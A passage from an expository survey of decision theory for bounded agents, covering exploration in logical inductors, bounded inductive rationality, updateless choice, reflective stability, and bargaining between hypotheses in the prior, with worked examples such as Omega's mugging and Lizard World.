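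Garrabrant's second example is a repeated mugging in which the predictor can foresee the exploration. Each day the agent sees a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and takes either $5 or $10. The predictor doesn't know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. Ignoring exploration, taking the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 averages $57.50 a day. But the agent finds that the $10 pays more on either bit, because there is no bonus on 0 and its choice on 1 doesn't affect the bonus. It learns to take the $10 every day, which averages $10 a day. Its record isn't misleading, and more experience only makes it more confident that the $10 pays more.

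*Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers letting others predict an agent's exploration. If the agent's own inductor can predict it too, there is again no incentive for the market to price the other actions accurately. And an agent that predictably tries cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma invites its opponent to defect, so it would probably learn not to cooperate. The post suggests trying out policies instead of single actions, such as cooperating with a slightly higher probability than the opponent does. An early stage of the inductor would choose the policy, so that players who had computed for longer could predict it. This is a forerunner of policy selection and depends just as much on which stage chooses the policy.

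### Acting on the most promising model

Asymptotic decision theory does not use exploration. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent has a finite list of models, each of which takes an agent as input and returns the payoff that agent would get. The agent discards any model whose output, when given the agent itself as input, doesn't match the payoffs the agent actually receives. From the remaining models, it picks the one with the highest attainable payoff and does what is best according to that model.

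In the 5-and-10 problem, two models fit the experience of an agent that has only ever taken the $5. In one, the $10 is worth $10, and in the other it is worth nothing. The agent acts on the more optimistic model, takes the $10 and gets it. If that model had been wrong, the agent would have found out and stopped using it. An agent using this method also takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent that relies on random exploration learns to take both.

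This optimism fails with an infinite list. One model might predict that pressing a button gives you an electric shock the first time and a reward every time after that, another that the rewards start after two shocks, another after three, and so on. After any number of shocks, some model still predicts that the next press will bring the reward, so the agent keeps pressing. With a finite list, what the agent can learn depends on which models someone included. The method also judges each decision separately, and it doesn't pay in the counterfactual mugging. The writeup gives a counterexample to one of the original theorems about the method's performance, and leaves a replacement as an open conjecture.

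### Estimates that the agent has to live up to

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, test an agent only on the choices it makes. The agent faces an endless sequence of decisions with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. For each decision, it picks an option and estimates the payoff it will receive. The theory never refers to the payoffs of the options the agent didn't pick.

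A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a payoff. The theory requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual payoffs on average in the long run. It also requires that if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep trying what that hypothesis recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these trials, the total amount by which payoffs fall short of promises grows without limit.

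An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates $5 has to test a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10. Every test pays the promised $10, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After the last rejection, its estimate must be at least $10. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn $10 on average, so it must take the $10 on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

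Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, controls the decision and receives the payoff. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, although the total allowance paid out per decision shrinks towards zero. A pessimistic hypothesis can't block the others the way the wealthy trader did in Garrabrant's market, because if it predicts that the $10 is worth nothing, it bids nothing and loses the auction.

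Starting conditions can still matter for a very long time. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) on day n. Suppose the $5 hypothesis bids 0.5 every day, on a scale where $10 is 1. If the $10 hypothesis is third on the list, it can outbid the $5 hypothesis after about 50 days. If it is hundredth, it needs about 10^2171 days.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much on average as any option that an efficient program can identify and whose payoff it can guarantee. The agent also earns at least the average payoff of an option whose payoffs are pseudorandom, so it learns to bet on remote binary digits of pi at the right odds. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take one box if doing so always yields the million. This condition holds if the predictor can foresee when the agent will try taking one box, but not if those trials surprise the predictor.

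Many theories of learning use a different standard, regret, which is the difference between what you earned and what the best option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which always choosing option A earns 0.75 and always choosing option B earns 0.25. Always choosing B has no regret, because A would have earned no more on the same occasion. Always choosing A has a regret of 0.25, because B would have earned 1. An agent that minimized regret would therefore choose B and earn a third as much as an agent that always chose A.

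In the mugging, the result of the two requirements depends on when the agent chooses. If it commits each day before learning the digit, paying is an option with pseudorandom payoffs that average $4,950, so it learns to earn at least that much. If it chooses after learning the digit, it can't always pay. If it did, it would receive $10,000 on odd days, and it would have to estimate $10,000 on those days because a hypothesis that promised this would always be right. On even days it would have to estimate at least $0, because a hypothesis that recommends refusing can promise $0 and always be right. These estimates average at least $5,000, but the agent would earn an average of only $4,950, so it would overestimate forever.

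Experience also doesn't settle how such agents treat each other. When two of them play a game repeatedly, they can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, one pair might learn to cooperate almost always and get about 2 each, while another pair gets barely more than 1 each. Both pairs meet the requirements, and the difference comes from their design.

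### Decisions with lasting effects and missing outcomes

The theory covers agents that try to maximize the payoff from the present decision and ignore its effect on later ones. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers the harder case where a reward can depend on any of the agent's past decisions, so a single trial can do permanent damage. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* outlines an auction for problems with several steps. The program that wins control pays its bid to the previous winner, and later receives the next winner's bid along with any reward. A program can therefore profit from a step that brings no immediate reward but leaves its successor in a better position. The paper presents this as a research proposal, without a guarantee like those for single decisions.

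Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, shows how little a record may reveal about options that nobody took. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses between a safe option that pays 2 and a risky one that pays 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. An adviser makes recommendations, and one of the two people knows everything the other knows and more. An observer sees the choices, the recommendations and the payoff of the chosen option. Three kinds of case are equally common:

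| Decision-maker chooses | Adviser recommends | Chance of success of the risky option if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

The observer sees the risky option's result only in the bottom row, where the chance is 80% in both situations, so even an infinite record looks the same in both. Yet in the middle row, following the adviser would average 2.6 in one situation and 1.8 in the other, compared with 2 for the safe option.

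Babichenko's example assumes that both people honestly pick what they think best. If they care only about being judged better informed and choose simultaneously, a scoring rule can identify the one who knows more. But with two options, no such rule can also guarantee more than half the payoff of the best decisions. A better solution is to ask both people to forecast the result of the option the decision-maker takes and compare their errors. In bounded inductive rationality, the agent similarly has to make estimates about its own choices.

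### A bet that happens once

A theory of learning can't tell you what odds to accept in a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could. Their agent must eventually assign even odds to remote binary digits of pi if those digits are pseudorandom, but it can start with different odds.

An agent that treats a single bet as one of a sequence of similar bets again has to choose the sequence. In the mugging on a 100-digit number N, the agent could learn from a long record exactly how often numbers of that size are prime, both overall and among those not divisible by 2 or 3. The first frequency favours refusing and the second favours paying, so the agent would still have to decide which one to use when it chose its policy.

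With Goldbach's conjecture, it isn't clear what the sequence would contain. Suppose Omega will ask for $100 if the conjecture is true, and will pay $10,000 if it is false and you would have paid. Paying is the better policy if you think the conjecture has a 5% chance of being false, but not if you think the chance is 0.5%. After a billion bets on digits of pi, two inductors could agree almost perfectly about new digits and still differ this much about Goldbach's conjecture.

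## Whether an agent should keep its prior or revise it

An agent may have to judge a bet on Goldbach's conjecture by probabilities it held before it had any relevant record, no matter how many digits of pi it has bet on. As it learns more, it has to decide whether to keep using those early probabilities. The main argument for keeping them is that an agent that expected to drop them would want to prevent itself from doing so.

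### The argument from self-modification

Slepnev's agent had to write a program that would face Omega in its place. The same reasoning applies if someone offers to alter the agent itself. On Monday it can't yet compute the digit, but it knows that on Tuesday it will compute it and then meet Omega. If someone offers on Monday to alter the agent so that it will pay, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent should accept, because paying is the better policy by its Monday probabilities.
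2. A sound way of deciding never gives an agent a reason to replace it with another. This is the requirement of reflective consistency.
3. So an agent that decides soundly will pay on Tuesday without being altered. To do this, it has to keep judging policies by Monday's probabilities, including its probabilities about arithmetic.

The argument takes the opinions the agent holds on Monday as given, however unreasonable they are. An agent that gave "odd" a probability of half a percent would turn the offer down, and by the same argument it should keep using that probability forever.

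The offer also has to arrive while the agent is still ignorant. An agent that first hears of Omega later never had a chance to accept it. Defenders of updateless choice cover this case by asking what the agent would have accepted earlier, but then they have to specify how much earlier. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) reports that people who work on the theory disagree about this. In the strongest version, the agent keeps commitments it would have made before it existed, when it could have known only what pure reason might reveal about the universe.

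A participant in the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* said that fixed logical priors are very likely the right answer if you want to know what program to write, but that it is much harder to say which decision theory you should follow yourself. The programmer is in the same position as the agent on Monday, while someone who has already computed the digit is not.

### Whether updateless agents are stable

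Reflective consistency is a reason to favour updateless choice only if updateless agents are themselves reflectively consistent. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that their consistency was only a conjecture, since he knew of no theorem proving it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since proved some basic results in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

Their simplest proof compares two policies. In one, a robot alters itself, say by rewiring a circuit with a soldering iron. In the other, the robot only pretends to use the iron, and afterwards does whatever the rewired robot would have done. If the world is fair, meaning that the robot's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good. An agent that chooses the best whole policy therefore never strictly prefers to alter itself.

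Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it has no later self to trust. They also prove a theorem for agents that choose each response separately, but it needs stronger assumptions. Each alteration can change only one response, and the agent must value its own future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They don't have a theorem for agents that are realistically uncertain about mathematics.

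The fairness assumption can fail. Suppose Omega can read instructions that the agent writes on Monday but can't predict what the agent will decide on Tuesday. Even an agent that would pay on Tuesday can't earn the reward unless it writes "pay" on Monday, so it has a reason to alter itself.

Even where the theorems apply, stability is a weak reason to keep a prior. The simplest theorem holds for any prior, so an agent with absurd beliefs about Omega is as stable as a well-informed one. The theorem supports the claim that a policy is better according to the agent's own prior, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept that prior.

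An agent can keep its prior and still use what it learns. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you watch some demonstration tosses first. Omega asks you for $10 on heads, and on tails gives you $100 if you would have paid. Paying is better if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Suppose you see ten heads in a row, which raises the probability of heads to 11/12. You should refuse if Omega considers only what you would do after that same demonstration, but pay if it averages over all the demonstrations you might have seen. An updateless agent gives the right answer in both cases without changing its prior, because its policy can depend on the demonstration.

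Demski and colleagues want an agent that is uncertain about arithmetic to use its calculations in the same way, since a logical inductor's early beliefs are "terrible". But an hour of thought, unlike a coin toss, isn't a definite observation. They suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as its observation. To plan for this, the inductor would need a probability for a sentence that lists all its prices, and that sentence is far longer than any it has priced so far. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for very long sentences that would let the inductor's changes in belief count as conditioning again. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further rules of this kind would make the agent stable. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced an updateless theory for logical inductors, but it wasn't very good.

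### Probabilities as degrees of caring

It is hard to see why an agent should still give "odd" a weight of one half after computing that the digit is even. One answer is that the weight always expressed how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, rather than a belief about the digit.

Expected utility theory allows this interpretation because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility. Suppose one person gives heads a probability of 1/2 and values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands. Another gives heads a probability of 1/4 but values a dollar three times as much if the coin lands heads. The two will make the same bets. Demski writes in the discussion under *Geometric UDT* (2025) that probabilities in updateless decision theory feel more like a "caring measure".

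If a prior measures how much an agent cares about each possible world, then seeing a coin land tails doesn't show that the prior was wrong. Neither does learning a mathematical fact. Slepnev suggested that a fixed logical prior would express its designer's "logical degrees of caring". The agent would then have to accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

It is also unclear what such an agent would care about. One reader called the idea a type error, because an agent cares about the structures that statements describe, not the statements themselves. No consistent structure of ordinary numbers fits "2 + 2 = 5". Another reader thought the laws of physics would never require anyone to accept a bargain that depended on 2 + 2 = 5. The reply was that you might need to accept bargains that depend on more complicated facts, which a future version of you will find just as trivial.

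On this view, paying Omega is better for an agent that cares enough about the world where the digit is odd, and worse for one that cares only about the actual world. Neither agent is mistaken, so the prior can't be refuted, but other agents don't have to share it.

### Lizard World

Demski meant his example of a weekly mugging based on a single coin flip or digit of pi to make readers doubt that an agent should keep its prior forever. Some readers sided with the updateless agent, which never stops paying. One would keep paying on a coin but was inclined never to pay on a digit of pi, because a universe with a different digit might be inconsistent with everything else. Another said the example was no different from Omega appearing once and asking for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and he now prefers another one.

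Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance that you would find yourself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they give you R dollars if your policy is to do what an updating agent would do. That includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R. An updateless agent on Earth therefore refuses to pay if R is above $4,950.

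More generally, if the prior probability of Lizard World is q, the agent refuses when

q × R > (1 − q) × 4,950.

R has to be above $490,050 at a probability of 1%, and above about $4.95 billion at one in a million. Even decades on Earth without seeing a lizard wouldn't change q, because the agent chooses by its prior. An agent that conditions would disregard Lizard World as soon as it was certain it was on Earth.

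The usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a large assumption. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange possibilities.

One reader pointed out that other lizards could reward paying, and that their rewards might cancel out the rewards for refusing. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would cancel. In a single mugging, the agent pays only if the expected rewards for refusing exceed those for paying by less than (1 − q) × $4,950. Demski still expects that, with a broad prior not designed to avoid this problem, remote possibilities would in many situations influence the agent more than what it knows about the situation it is in.

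### Learning slowly

Demski offers two conditions that would prevent this. Let P0 be the agent's prior and Pn that prior conditioned on everything the agent has observed through week n.

Learning-UDT requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pn. This includes P0, the agent's original prior. The condition restricts which priors are acceptable, because the same decisions must eventually maximize expected utility under P0, P1, P2 and the rest. A prior that gives too much weight to Lizard World fails the condition, because refusing every new mugging on Earth maximizes expected utility under P0, but paying maximizes it under Pn once the agent has ruled out the lizards.

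Eventual Learning changes the agent instead of restricting its prior. In week t, the agent chooses its policy using P_f(t), where f(t) can lag far behind t but must grow without limit. Policy selection has the same form but uses stages of a logical inductor instead of observations.

Suppose f(t) is the square root of t, rounded down. Omega tosses a coin in week 10, it lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 every week from then on. Through week 99, the agent uses beliefs from week 9 or earlier, so it pays. In week 100, it uses its beliefs from week 10 and stops, having paid $9,000. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent could keep paying indefinitely, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss. It would also ignore the lizards once f(t) reached the week it became certain it was on Earth.

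For this agent, paying on the single coin is better in week 99 and worse in week 100, and a different f would move the switch to another week. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He uses it to show that updateless agents can fail to learn. Yet people who apply the theory to a decision problem assume that the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces. He leaves open which priors would let an ordinary updateless agent satisfy the condition.

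He attributes the main objection to an imaginary critic. An updateless agent gives up money in its own situation only if it believes that doing so is linked to a large enough gain in another possibility, which is a good reason by its own beliefs. If it plans to ignore the link from week 100 on, it would pay before the toss to change that plan, since each further week of paying is worth $4,950 by its prior. If it leaves such links out of its prior, it has to explain why reality doesn't contain them, or it is deluding itself.

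Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid endless muggings or lizards. His answer is that "prior reason" and "good reason" are different things, because a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. The critic replies that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. That is true of rival beliefs that the agent can write out in full, since it will judge them by its own. But Alice can trust Bob's beliefs more than hers without knowing what they are. On learning that Bob gives X a probability of y, she adopts y herself:

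P_Alice(X given P_Bob(X) = y) = y.

An agent can trust its own later beliefs in the same way that Alice trusts Bob's. The critic says Alice's trust is still ordinary conditioning, with Bob's opinion as the evidence. Demski answers that Alice would need a probability for every set of beliefs Bob might have, and if his mind is as large as hers, she may not have room for them all.

A commenter on Demski's post doubted that any general rule could determine whether an agent should keep its prior or revise it. An agent that updates can be harmed by what it learns, but one that doesn't update is stuck with its early mistakes, and nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe.

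The game of chicken illustrates both dangers. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver pays the other $100. If both swerve, nothing happens, and if neither does, each loses $1,000. Going straight is better if the chance that the other driver will swerve is above 90%. A driver who waits to see what the other does will have to give way to one who has visibly committed to going straight, so each has a reason to commit before learning anything. If both start out 95% sure that the other will swerve, each expects to gain $45 by going straight. Both therefore commit, and each loses $1,000.

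Demski replied to the reader that in repeated problems, an agent can pay some of the time and get part of the benefit of each approach. The reader answered that this doesn't help with any single decision. In the reader's view, whether it is better to keep a prior depends on the agent's actual environment, so researchers should study particular priors and environments instead of looking for a universal rule.

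Another commenter would have the agent keep its prior about physical facts but learn freely about logical ones. Such an agent pays when the outcome depends on a coin, but refuses when it depends on a digit the agent has already computed. This never discourages the agent from thinking, but on Monday it would still want someone to alter it so that it pays on Tuesday. The boundary between the two kinds of fact is also unclear, since an agent can read a digit of pi in a printed table instead of calculating it.

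### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider an agent that commits itself and then discovers a possibility it had never considered. They worry that races to commit first could push early AI systems into this position. They propose that the agent revise its prior to include the new possibility and then follow the policy it should have adopted at the outset, judged by the revised prior.

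For example, suppose an agent that pays Omega has never thought of No-mega, a rival who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused. When the agent thinks of No-mega, it decides that it should have given a 40% chance from the start to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Refusing is the better policy when that chance is above about one third, so the agent stops paying. It still gives the coin a probability of one half. It hasn't conditioned on anything, because its old prior had no probability for No-mega.

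Macé and colleagues recognize that others might exploit such an agent by choosing which possibilities to bring to its attention. The proposal also makes every verdict provisional, because paying can be better under the prior you now think you should have had and worse under the one you will endorse later.

It isn't obvious how to apply this to arithmetic. An agent that had always considered both parities of a digit would keep paying after computing it, because it hadn't overlooked either possibility. But an agent that gave a 100-digit number a 50% chance of being prime, because it had never thought about how common primes are, seems to have overlooked something. If it can revise its probability to account for that, it needs a reason not to revise it again after a full primality test. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski edited in May 2026, describes the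 approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, but doesn't specify which.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another way to limit the influence of strange possibilities is to have the hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other. John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Demski tries this on an agent that has $500 and faces five muggings on the same coin:

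| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on the winning side | Final wealth on the losing side | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its average wealth pays all five times. One that maximizes the product pays twice, so it gets some of the benefit without being ruined if it loses.

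This result assumes that each side would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each side would keep its $500 instead, the losing side would gain nothing from any deal and would refuse to pay even once. The outcome depends heavily on this fallback, which someone has to choose.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski proposes that the fallback should be whatever an updating agent would do. His example is a machine that has to find out whether its makers value puppies or rainbows, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis concerns only the universe in which it is true, an updateless machine does best by finding out what its makers value and producing that, for an expected value of 95.

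But people can care about what happens in universes other than their own. If, under each hypothesis, the makers care equally about both universes, a policy of always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, while a policy of finding out what they value still has 95. The updateless machine will then make rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that its makers value puppies.

Bargaining prevents this because it guarantees each hypothesis at least what it would get from an updating machine. In this example, no deal would give both hypotheses more, so the machine makes what its makers value. An updateless agent could have chosen the same policy if its prior had given puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of one half. Demski calls the original probabilities the honest prior and the probabilities that justify the bargain the fair prior.

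It is less clear that his method deals with Lizard World. An updating agent refuses to pay on Earth, so the lizards already reward it in the fallback. Any policy of paying would lower the agent's expected utility under the lizard hypothesis. If Earth and Lizard World are the only two hypotheses, the bargaining agent refuses to pay, just as the updateless agent does when R is large.

The result also depends on how you divide the prior into hypotheses. In a single mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains nothing under the losing one, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both sides of the coin, the agent can pay. Demski notes another weakness. If policies rank in exactly opposite orders under two hypotheses, no policy can improve the outcome under both, so the product of gains can't distinguish between policies. To call a choice better by this method, you have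 to specify the fallback and the division into hypotheses as well as the honest prior.

### From our prior to the correct prior

One reader thought the updateless machine was right to make only rainbows. The reader argued that if each hypothesis about the makers' values counts an outcome equally in either universe, there is no point in finding out which hypothesis is true, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, as long as the 50–50 split is the best statement of what the makers want. But if the split expresses their uncertainty about values they can't yet articulate, a machine that learns would serve their true values better.

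Demski takes the same view of priors. Suppose you could build an updateless machine with exactly the right goals and only had to choose its prior. You would naturally choose your own, but you don't know exactly what it is, and the machine might be able to work it out better than you can. If you had narrowed it down to two candidates, you would want the machine to learn which was right instead of forever averaging over both. He thinks we are in the machine's position, because we are still working out which probabilities to endorse.

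A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already handle this. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. The agent does the computation if it has time, and otherwise opens neither. Demski replied that the trouble comes from hypotheses about one world that depend on what happens in others. Such hypotheses may be nonsense, but he thinks it is hard to exclude all nonsense from a broad prior without learning.

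Demski speaks of finding "the correct prior" instead of "our prior". He accepts that this is a kind of realism about probability, though he calls it "subjectively objective". A tossed coin lands one way or the other, so a probability of one half can't be correct by matching the result. He regards a toss as fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence whose frequency of heads seems to approach one half, with no other pattern he could exploit.

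If there is a correct prior, paying can be objectively better even if nobody yet holds that prior. Demski's test for a fair coin would also work for remote digits of pi, but not for a single question like Goldbach's conjecture.

### Commitments about the future

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* recommends giving up the search for a prior to return to, arguing that a prior that doesn't capture something about reality is just a mistaken belief. An agent that conditions on evidence can often recover from a bad prior, but an updateless agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

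The proposed alternative is an agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make about the future, and evaluates them with evidential decision theory. Suppose it computes a digit of pi on day 500. If it first thinks of Omega's offer on day 400, it commits to paying and keeps that commitment, but if it first thinks of the offer on day 600, it refuses. Whether paying is better therefore depends on what the agent knew when it first considered the offer, and two agents that make the same discoveries in a different order can end up with permanently different policies.

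The post describes this method as "heuristic and ramshackle" and says it may have many of the same problems as updateless choice. If the agent can alter itself freely from the moment it exists, it may make permanent commitments while it knows almost nothing. The method may be somewhat safer with logical facts, because the agent can use whatever mathematics it has already worked out each time it makes a commitment, and it might need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to commit. Otherwise, someone would have to give the agent a prior cautious enough that nearly all commitments look bad until it knows more.
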